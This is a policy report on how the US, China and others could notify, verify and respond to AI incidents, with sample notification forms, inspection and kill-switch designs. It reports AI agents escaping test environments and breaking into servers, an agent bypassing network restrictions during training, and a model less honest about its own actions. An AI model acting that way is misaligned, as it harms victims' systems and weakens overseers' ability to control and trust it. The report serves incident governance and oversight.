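Both offices may struggle to find out what happened inside a company. Delo notes that many of China's best specialists work in research institutes that cannot demand a developer's internal logs. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up, is developing ways to report hacks and other incidents to the government, but it isn't a regulator.

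### Deadlines and drills

The European Union's system for radiation emergencies, ECURIE, requires a state to send an alert when it decides to take measures to protect its own population. Members can also send voluntary information messages about smaller events, and have sent more than 20 since 2001. Negotiators could use the same trigger for AI alerts. For example, if the US government told American power companies to disconnect a particular agent because it was dangerous, it would also have to notify the Chinese government.

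An AI channel could add a third level for incidents still under way. The figures below are a starting point for negotiators, since no two governments have tried anything like them for AI. The time limit for the first message starts when the national watch office has reasonable grounds to believe a listed incident has happened.

| Tier | Typical case | First message | Reply | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
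| Urgent | Agents may still be active in the other country, or stolen weights are uncontained | 1 hour | Receipt in 15 minutes, first answer in 2 hours | Every 6 hours |
| Prompt | The system has stopped, but the other side has something to fix | 24 hours | Receipt in 1 hour, first answer in 24 hours | Every 3 days until closed |
| Routine | Near misses, new weaknesses, trends | Monthly exchange | At the next exchange | None |

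The one-hour limit matches the one China sets for its own critical infrastructure operators, and the 24-hour limit follows the health regulations. Under the middle tier, if OpenAI had had 72 hours after 12 August to tell Washington about the Medicare breach, and Washington another 24 to tell Canberra, the warning would have arrived by 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email. It would also have gone to an office with someone on duty rather than to a public mailbox.

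With a deadline this short, some warnings will turn out to be wrong. The sender should be able to withdraw a warning with a short closing message, and neither side should treat the withdrawal as an admission of anything. Otherwise officials will delay warnings until they are sure.

Drills would show whether the deadlines are realistic. The IAEA runs regular exercises under the nuclear conventions. The simplest check whether national contact points respond, and the largest simulate a whole accident. Drills for AI incidents could begin with a daily test message and an unannounced one each quarter, sent in the middle of the other side's night. Once a year, the two offices could work through an invented incident with a developer and an infrastructure operator on each side. They should measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can disconnect a server, since an official's quick acknowledgment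 is not enough if an engineer doesn't see the warning for hours.

### A sample notification

In this invented case, an American developer is training an unreleased model when some of its agents get out of the test environment. At 02:10 UTC on 9 March 2027 they enter a server belonging to an electricity company in Shandong. The developer notices at 04:20, stops the run at 04:35 and calls the American watch office at 05:00. The office sends this message at 05:50.

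| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Type | Real event, not an exercise. First notice. Urgent |
| 2. Sent, and next update | 9 March 2027, 05:50 UTC. Next update by 11:50 UTC |
| 3. Reason for notice | An AI system acting outside its developer's intentions entered computers in China |
| 4. What happened | Agents from an internal training run entered one server at about 02:10 UTC, found a password there and used it to reach a second |
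| 5. Computers affected | Two network addresses (attached). Public records assign them to an electricity company in Shandong. We do not know whether they connect to grid controls |
| 6. Current state | The developer stopped the run at 04:35 UTC. We do not know whether the agents left programs behind |
| 7. Cause | Assumed: the agents were looking for data to complete a forecasting task. Confidence: low |
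| 8. Government role | No US government body ordered this activity or knew of it before 05:00 UTC |
| 9. Suggested action | Isolate both servers, keep their logs, change the password, and look for programs or scheduled tasks added after 02:10 UTC |
| 10. Evidence available | The developer's connection logs, by 09:00 UTC |
| 11. Others informed | None. The developer has not contacted the company |
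| 12. Handling | In confidence, for Chinese officials and the affected company |
| 13. Contact | Duty officer and technical officer, by secure text or phone, in English and Chinese |

Most of these fields follow the Convention's list of data. Fields 5 to 7 record what Washington doesn't know, so it can send the message in under an hour and correct it later. Fixed choices in fields 1 and 3 would need no translation during an emergency.

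Field 8 matters most politically, but it is worth little on its own. An official involved in unofficial US–China talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that militaries typically assume an incident was intentional, and that a country can't prove otherwise without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and transparency. The technical fields help a bit, because engineers in Shandong can immediately check the two addresses and the times against their own records. A government that wanted to keep its access to the grid would also be unlikely to tell them which password to change.

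The form leaves out the developer's name and how the model works. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, and here anonymity does not harm the victim on the first day. Beijing will soon want the name, and could probably work it out from the addresses. A form for stolen weights would need different fields: which listed model the thief took, what it can do, and where copies have appeared.

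Beijing should be able to use the same form to ask a question. If the electricity company noticed the intruder at 03:00, Chinese officials would fill in fields 1 to 5 and ask whether the activity came from an American system. Washington would have two hours to give a first answer, even if it could only say that it had started calling developers. Such enquiries may be more useful than notifications. After the attack on Hugging Face, a specific question with times and addresses might have helped OpenAI's staff find the right logs much sooner.

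### Two countries or many

A channel between the United States and China would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the developer was American and the victim Australian. It also would not have covered the British institute's test or the hacking attempts on Canada's national archive.

Elmgren and Koh favour limiting membership to the United States and China because they lead in frontier AI, and because each additional government brings its own agenda and slows agreement. This is a good reason to start with those two. The danger that a warning will be mistaken for a cover story is also greatest between rivals, whereas Australia, a US ally, never suspected that Washington had attacked its health service.

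Separate arrangements between pairs of countries would become unwieldy, since twenty countries would need 190 of them to connect everyone. Under the Convention on nuclear accidents, each party gives its contact details to the IAEA, which circulates an up-to-date list and passes on warnings. The Convention also allows smaller groups to make closer arrangements. No agency plays the IAEA's role for AI, and the current American administration would probably oppose creating one.

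But the useful part is mostly a list of contacts. Governments could each name one contact point, agree on a common form and let any willing member keep the directory. The United States could offer this to Australia, Canada and Britain without waiting for China. The agreement with China could also copy the Convention's rule that a state warns every country an accident may affect, so that each party would also have to warn countries outside the agreement. Australia could not enforce that promise, but with such a warning it would have known on 16 August which server to fix.

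Warnings about stolen weights are an exception, because each additional government that learns a dangerous model has been stolen might try to get a copy. These warnings should go first to the few states that can help contain the theft, and to others only when they have something to do about it.

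## Checking that a report is true and complete

In the invented Shandong case, Washington tells Beijing that an American company's agents accidentally broke into two Chinese servers. Chinese officials then need to know whether the break-in happened as Washington described and whether Washington left out any others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of AI development in the same way. A checker has to confirm that the developer described its declared uses of compute accurately and that it had no undeclared ones.

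Omissions are much harder to check because inspectors don't know where to look. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2014 inspectors had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. In May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that President Assad had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. The munitions came to light only after his government fell.

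### The model from aviation

Aviation has long investigated accidents without first settling who is at fault. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) works. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) explains that an inquiry's sole objective under Annex 13 is to prevent further accidents, and that any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. The same no-blame principle covers near misses, which matters for AI because most known AI incidents have done little damage.

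The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. A country with a special interest, such as one whose citizens were on board, can also send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the expert may visit the scene, see the factual information that the lead country releases, and receive the final report. AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) reports that other participating countries can comment on the draft, and that the lead authority must either amend it or attach their comments. In the Shandong case, a similar rule would let Beijing put its objections on record, so the two governments could finish a report without agreeing on every point.

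A break-in by an AI agent can leave evidence in two countries, on the victim's servers and on the developer's, whereas an air crash leaves the wreckage in one. Each government should therefore lead the inquiry on its own territory, and the two governments should produce a single timeline together.

It is also easier to leave blame aside when everyone accepts that the event was an accident, which Beijing doubts in this case. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this by having inspectors establish what happened and a political body, the Executive Council, decide whether a state broke the rules. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, judges that the system worked well until chemical attacks in Syria and in Salisbury, England, split the member states over whether inspectors should also name the attacker. An AI inquiry could report the agents' task,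 who started the run and what the agents did, and leave each government to draw its own conclusion about intent.

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators can use only the evidence that somebody has kept. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The text in a model's context at each step is usually lost with the request unless somebody records it. Logs last for as long as the company keeps them. Weights and training data last longest but usually stay with the developer. The harmed party can therefore seldom get the evidence that would best explain the harm.

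Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence. The firm, which has the logs but not the model, can support only a medium-confidence finding. The outside regulator has even less evidence because the developer has since updated the model. Under an incident agreement, the harmed government would start with roughly as little evidence as that regulator.

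*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, the model's written reasoning, its use of tools, the exact version and settings, and a record of changes between versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's memory, which developers should save in full if the agent can rewrite it. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder" for agents that aims to capture network traffic as well as what the agent's own software logs. The network record is useful when an agent has left its test environment, since the developer's usual logging may not cover it there.

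How long to keep the records is a separate question. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's practice in 2025 of storing users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach only after 54 days, so under a 30-day limit on test records, the evidence could have been deleted before anyone knew to look for it. Even six months might be too short. Transluce found that agents had got round access limits on 6 March, and published the finding about 200 days later. A year would be safer, at least for records of internal training runs and tests, which contain less customer data than records of ordinary use.

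A developer could still alter its logs before showing them to anyone. To guard against this, each side could send the other a hash of its logs with its first message. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the code. The two sides would then exchange the relevant extracts, and neither could rewrite its account to fit the other's. Hashes can't show that the logs were accurate to begin with, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists efficient tamper-resistant storage among the problems that need more research. But if times and commands in the California logs match records in Shandong that the developer hasn't seen, Beijing has good evidence of what the agents did, though not of whether anyone told them to do it.

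### Running it again

Investigators can test the American explanation by giving the same model the same task in a sealed copy of the environment. If the agents break in again without being told to, an accident becomes much more believable, although someone could still have ordered the original break-in.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) shows why even honest accounts are worth checking. The researchers checked 253 recorded incidents involving AI agents and confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. According to one headline, an agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. The researchers then replicated 96 incidents, favouring those with the most detailed sources and excluding any that required training a model. An inquiry into an unreleased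 model would often be harder than these replications.

A developer can update or delete a model between the incident and the inquiry, whereas an aircraft's wreckage stays as it is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and data that produced it. There is no standard way to do this yet. In the meantime, a simpler rule would help. A developer could switch off a model after an incident but would have to keep an unaltered copy until the inquiry ends.

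The same model may also behave differently from one run to the next, because its output is partly random and the websites it visits change. Suppose an agent breaks in on 1% of runs. Investigators who ran the task 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no break-in, and they would need about 300 runs to cut that chance to 5%. The two governments should therefore agree on the number of runs beforehand, and shouldn't treat a failure to reproduce the incident as proof of a lie.

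### Letting experts in

Much of this work requires an outsider to see the company's systems. OpenAI allowed that after the Hugging Face hack, but only for the week of the attack. An agreement should give investigators access covering the whole period from the first sign of trouble to the last. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access or a special connection to the model with technical support from the developer.

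Choosing the experts will be difficult. Challenge inspections for chemical weapons exclude nationals of both the accusing and the accused state. Applying the same rule to frontier AI would rule out many of the people who understand the systems, and China may not regard experts from American allies as neutral. A mixed team with a chair from a third country looks more realistic.

The experts can do their checks without taking the weights away. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe secure areas on AI chips that run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. They caution that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

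The chemical rules suggest another way to protect secrets. An inspected state may limit sample analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. Investigators of an AI incident could similarly search the developer's logs by server address and time window and see only the matching lines. This would also protect the victim, since China would hardly want American engineers exploring an electricity company's network.

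### Finding incidents nobody reported

If nobody reports an incident, the most likely source of information is the victim. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but Services Australia did not, and Australian authorities were investigating why, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. Some incidents, such as a theft of weights or an agent loose inside its developer's own network, have no victim abroad to notice them. Outside researchers can find traces that agents leave in public, as Transluce did, but they can't see inside a laboratory.

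The remaining way to check a report is through insiders. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and staff interviews to work well. Both papers are about violations of development rules, and many people would have to help hide a large AI project. Their estimates are probably too optimistic for incidents, which a few engineers, a manager and a lawyer may be able to hide. Governments are also unlikely to protect employees who report to a foreign rival, which they may treat as spying. The best an agreement can do is require each side to protect those who report to its own national office.

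Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anyone's permission, but their findings are awkward to use. Other countries can't easily check them, as Baker and colleagues note, and a public accusation may expose the source. If an agency learned of a hidden incident by hacking into a laboratory, it would itself have committed an intrusion. It is safer to use the findings to ask a question through the incident channel, such as whether any of the other side's systems had contacted a given server on a given day.

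Each government could also declare once a year that it knows of no listed incidents beyond those it has reported, relying on signed statements from its developers. This would make hiding an incident riskier, because anyone who did so would have to lie in writing, and a whistleblower would have a specific statement to contradict.

Random checks of developers' records would add little, because incidents are rare. If one run in 10,000 contained an incident, inspectors who read 300 runs would have a 3% chance of finding one, and they would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Automatically searching all the records for connections to outside computers would be better.

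### Inspections on demand

A challenge inspection goes further, by letting one party demand access to a place that the other never declared. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list such inspections among the ways to find hidden AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for them, set out in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

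1. The accusing state names the country and explains its concern. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, acknowledges the request within an hour.
2. The accused state learns the exact location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. It must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of their arrival, and bring the inspectors there within 36.
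4. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of the site, they can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. After that, the accused state's version applies.
5. The inspectors must have access no later than 108 hours after entering the country.

The accused state can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it covers is unrelated to the alleged violation. It cannot veto an inspection, and Trapp notes that the Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority.

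The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is strong on paper. No state had used it by July 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the Convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. States have preferred missions that the OPCW assembles case by case, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. In March 2026, France and others made a joint request for clarification, a milder step under the same article, recorded in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

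The reluctance is understandable, because a request reveals what the accuser knows and invites a request in return, and an inspection that finds nothing may seem to clear the accused. But some lawyers think governments have been too timid. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018, after the chemical attack in Douma, should have asked for an inspection instead.

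Some practical obstacles are mundane. By May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW which airports or border crossings its inspectors should use, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. The parties to an AI agreement would need to settle visas and entry points when they signed it.

The timetable for challenge inspections of chemical plants would also fail for AI. The accused state can have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. It is hard to clean up a chemical plant in that time, but an engineer can delete a log in seconds. The state may also log off its computers, which makes sense at a chemical plant, but in an AI laboratory the computers hold the evidence. In a challenge inspection for AI, the state should have to preserve all records from the moment of the request and send hashes of them within an hour or so. The inspectors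 could then arrive days later without losing much evidence.

This administration resists outside bodies, so the United States is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in an American laboratory soon. A right to demand clarification, with a deadline for the answer and a duty to preserve records, is a more realistic start.

### When reporting pays

A government or company that has had an incident can compare the cost of reporting it with the risk of hiding it. Let *C* be the cost of reporting, including embarrassment, lost business and any restrictions that follow. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and *S* the extra penalty for having hidden the incident. Hiding it then costs *p* × *S* on average, so reporting pays only if

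*C* < *p* × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *S*.

The figures below are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | *C* | *S* | Reporting pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting brings embarrassment and some extra work | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Reporting also brings an automatic halt to the system | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| The halt also applies to anyone caught hiding an incident | 30 | 70 | 43% |
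| Strong protection for those who report | 4 | 40 | 10% |

If reporting an incident triggers an automatic halt, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile triples, to 75%. In Syria, munitions stayed hidden for more than a decade, even with inspectors in the country and the world watching. A 75% chance of discovering a theft of weights that only a few employees know about seems out of reach.

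The main lesson is that reporting an incident should have light consequences and hiding one should carry a heavy penalty. Any heavy restriction should depend on the incident, however it comes to light, so that a country that hides an incident faces it too. In the third row, this lowers the threshold considerably but still leaves it well above 25%. The first automatic step after a report should therefore place little burden on the reporting country, such as preserving records and cutting the system's access to the other country's computers.

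The chance of discovery also varies by type of incident. A break-in at a well-run foreign company is fairly likely to come out, and silence could lead the other government to mistake an accident for an attack, so honest reporting should often be the better choice. Incidents that stay inside a laboratory are the most likely to go unreported, so protecting people who report them matters most.

Hiding several incidents is riskier than the simple formula suggests. Suppose a developer hides five incidents, each with an independent 10% chance of coming out. The chance that at least one does is 41%, and a single discovery can lead to a search that exposes the rest, much as the Hugging Face hack led OpenAI to the Medicare breach. With *C* at 10 and *S* at 40, hiding one incident would benefit the developer, but hiding all five would not if one discovery exposed the rest.

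The formula assumes governments and companies are more calculating than they are, and nobody can estimate *p*, the chance of discovery, precisely. It is also doubtful that rival states would face the penalty, *S*. No state admitted to the ruthenium release of 2017, so the others had nobody to penalise. For companies, *S* can be too small. If a report would cost a firm $10 million in business, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to report even if discovery were certain.

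### No-blame and amnesty

A no-blame inquiry fits the formula well because it lowers *C* without changing *S*. Aviation's success with major accidents is limited evidence for this approach, because an airline can hardly hide a crash. With *p* close to 100%, an airline would be better off reporting even under much harsher rules. Near misses are a better comparison, since a crew can often keep one to itself and will report it only if *C* is very low.

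But no-blame rules can't protect a company from every consequence of reporting. A company that reports a break-in still reveals that its controls failed, and it may lose customers. The rules should protect only the act of reporting, because extending them to those who hid an incident would eliminate *S*.

An amnesty forgives past concealment, which makes it riskier. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance of an amnesty before anyone discovers the incident it concealed, the expected penalty falls from 40 to 20, and the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from 25% to 50%. An incident agreement could reasonably offer one amnesty for earlier incidents when it takes effect, with a closing date and a clear statement that there won't be another.

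Syria offers some support for this. Since Assad's fall, the new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents. United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved. The weapons were the same, but the new government had little to lose by disclosing them because it could blame its predecessor. It also had different aims, so this isn't a clean test.

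Late reports need a smaller penalty than concealed incidents. Suppose a company misses the deadline and reconsiders a month later. If it faces the full penalty of 40 for coming forward, it does better to stay quiet, because it then loses 40 only if someone finds out. With a lateness surcharge of 5 instead, it would lose 15 by reporting, which is better than staying quiet if the chance of discovery is above 37.5%. The surcharge could grow each week, so that a company in OpenAI's position in August would have a reason to report immediately instead of waiting until September to finish its investigation.

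## Agreeing the response in advance

In the Shandong case, the American developer stopped the run before Washington sent its message, so the two governments would have had little to do beyond cleaning up the servers. It would be harder to respond if many customers already used the model, or if a type of training kept producing agents that break into computer systems. Someone would have to decide whether to withdraw the model or stop the training, while one government demanded it and the other worried about falling behind. The two governments could decide much of this beforehand.

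### From sharing data to pausing together

The least demanding promise is to share technical data, such as the addresses and log extracts that show what an agent did. A slightly stronger one is to help the victim. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and it has reported flaws in open-source software to the people who maintain it. A government could promise that its developers will also notify victims and report flaws, and that engineers will be available if the victim wants them.

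Restricting a model is a greater burden on the developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. Neither model had been released. Withdrawing a released model would disrupt customers, and a developer can't withdraw weights it has published.

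A more demanding promise would be to pause a whole class of training, such as all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) in which agents use tools. The most demanding would be for developers in both countries to pause together, so that neither country gains from the other's incident.

### Three designs

Zhang and colleagues start from China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of an emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They want Chinese regulators to require every frontier developer to have a "frontier safety policy" that states how it will test for dangerous capabilities, which results cross a threshold, and what it will do in that case. These policies fit the prevention and monitoring phases, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that require fire resistance rather than to fire escapes.

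Voluntary versions already exist. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on development or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of company policies.

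This approach is quick because the developer has already chosen its response, but it depends on tests that detect the danger. OpenAI's long-running model shows how tests can miss it. An incident agreement could cover such failures by treating a listed incident as if the model had crossed a threshold. The developer would then have to take the measures in its own policy, so no official in Beijing would need to give orders to an American company.

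*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), recommends drafting AI treaties now and leaving them dormant until a crisis makes governments willing to use them. Its precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases called hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft of the amendment was ready years before governments agreed to it. The AI treaties would have a fixed core of obligations and optional modules for different kinds of crisis, and crossing an agreed red line would activate the relevant protocols. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would get formal powers in a crisis instead of a purely advisory role. Companies would prepare ways to shut models down and distribute fixes.

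Governments would still have to decide to use a draft treaty, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that this depends on political will at the time. Their case studies suggest when that will might be missing. Governments responded well to the 2008 financial crisis because the harm was widely shared, the cause was clear and capable institutions already existed. They cooperated much less on COVID-19 because they disputed its origin and blamed each other. The Shandong break-in looks more like COVID-19, because only China suffers harm and there is an obvious party to blame. A dormant treaty would suit a market crash that hurt both countries, but a break-in needs duties that are already in force.

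The third design would give the institutes the most power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that lets training above a compute threshold continue only while the institutes judge the risk acceptable. The institutes would set the threshold and test models during training, with access to their inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty is therefore a limit on development rather than an incident agreement. It would ideally cover military models too, and it would not exempt an international laboratory.

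The main difficulty is finding evidence that a system is safe. The British institute has said that its tests can't certify this, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably won't help anyone build a weapon, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can carry out the dangerous work with the model's help, though such a trial could take months. Others would stop work until the developer proves that its model is safe. After an incident this seems fair, because the developer's safeguards have already failed once.

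| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased emergency response | The developer, under a policy that regulators require | Tests of dangerous capabilities | As soon as a result crosses the threshold |
| Ready-made protocols | Governments, with advice from the institutes | An agreed red line has been crossed | As soon as governments agree to activate the draft |
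| Conditional treaty | The institutes decide, and states carry out the pause | Model tests, security audits and developers' safety arguments | At testing intervals the institutes set, with no deadline for a finding |

The institutes are not ready for this role. CAISI lacks the powers over companies that it would need. The British institute ran the July test that went wrong, so any treaty would need to bar institutes from judging their own incidents.

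### What OpenAI did in August and September

OpenAI has twice paused work after incidents. After the Hugging Face hack, it immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold on that date.

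The August post also set a rule for stopping work. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up worrying behaviour. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

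OpenAI's new arrangements failed a month later. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

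OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further, but would not resume training the model involved. Work restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Closing only the original gap would have missed these.

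On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job gets an identification number from Control Room. Jobs that involve agents also need an approved safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks the number with Control Room.
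3. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses its later requests.
4. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, so the stop works whether or not that code responds to it.

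The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop. Under the August targets, the alert and the check before that order could take an hour, so the stop would account for about 1% of the total time. An agreement should therefore set a deadline that runs from the first alert. Anyone writing a similar rule would want to know how often OpenAI uses Control Room and how many stops follow false alarms, but OpenAI has published neither figure, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

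OpenAI now reviews safety before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company accepts that this slows releases, but its rivals didn't have to slow down with it. Days before the August post, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

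A coordinated pause has not followed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed early-stage training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Around the start of December, OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared capability limits, which a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They did not say who would enforce them. Their preferred measure is how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published scores rely on internal code, so nobody else can check them.

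### How a restriction ends

A government will be more willing to accept a restriction if it knows how the restriction will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms control and environmental treaties as possible precedents. None of these treaties lists the conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose. Most deal only with expiry or withdrawal.

Finke assumes that NATO members and China have signed a cap on training compute. Finke then grades the possible exits from the cap on accuracy (whether the exit reflects a real fall in risk), how easily everyone can tell that the condition is met, and how much freedom the exit leaves each state. The grades are Finke's own judgement.

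| Exit condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify | State's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap stays unless all agree to end it | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed date, followed by a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI incidents for a period | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
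| Progress on safety, judged by tests or experts | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed end date is the simplest way to lift a cap, but reaching that date doesn't mean the danger has passed. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the time preparing for a burst of training, and lobbyists know when to press their governments.

A safety test addresses the danger directly, but it may not be possible to write a good one. Finke describes a test of how well a system resists misuse. In about 3,000 hours of private testing, no tester got harmful output on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had lifted a restriction after the private test would have lifted it too early.

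Finke also considers a council of experts whose approval would lift the cap. States may disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and would resent being overruled. The recommendation therefore leaves the final decision to the states. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

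This has some weak points:

- The cap ends unless the parties agree to extend it, so a state that wants it gone can simply refuse every proposal. Finke suggests letting a subset of signatories decide, but the United States and China would each probably insist on belonging to it.
- States disagree about what counts as an extraordinary event. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise its departure.
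- The notice period assumes that a new competitor has still to build its data centre. Four months could be too long if one already had the chips and the building, and Finke accepts that construction may get faster.
- A five-year compute cap would loosen every year as training became more efficient.

Five years is also much too long for a response to one incident. OpenAI needed 11 days to find and fix the weaknesses behind its September incident. A pause after an incident could last 14 or 30 days, unless the two sides' engineers agreed that the fault was still there. The developer could end it sooner by passing a test that both sides had chosen beforehand. The absence of incidents would be a poor condition for ending a pause, because it would reward both governments for not reporting any.

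### Automatic or negotiated

The September incident is a good argument for automatic responses. A reviewer had seen the alert, but the run continued for hours because people weren't sure what the rules required. Two governments would be slower, and they would also bargain. Beijing might ask for chips in return for its log files, and Washington might withhold help until Beijing dropped a public accusation. If the agreement already requires each step, neither side has to offer concessions to get it. A government that suspends a model because the agreement requires it also admits less than one that appears to have chosen to.

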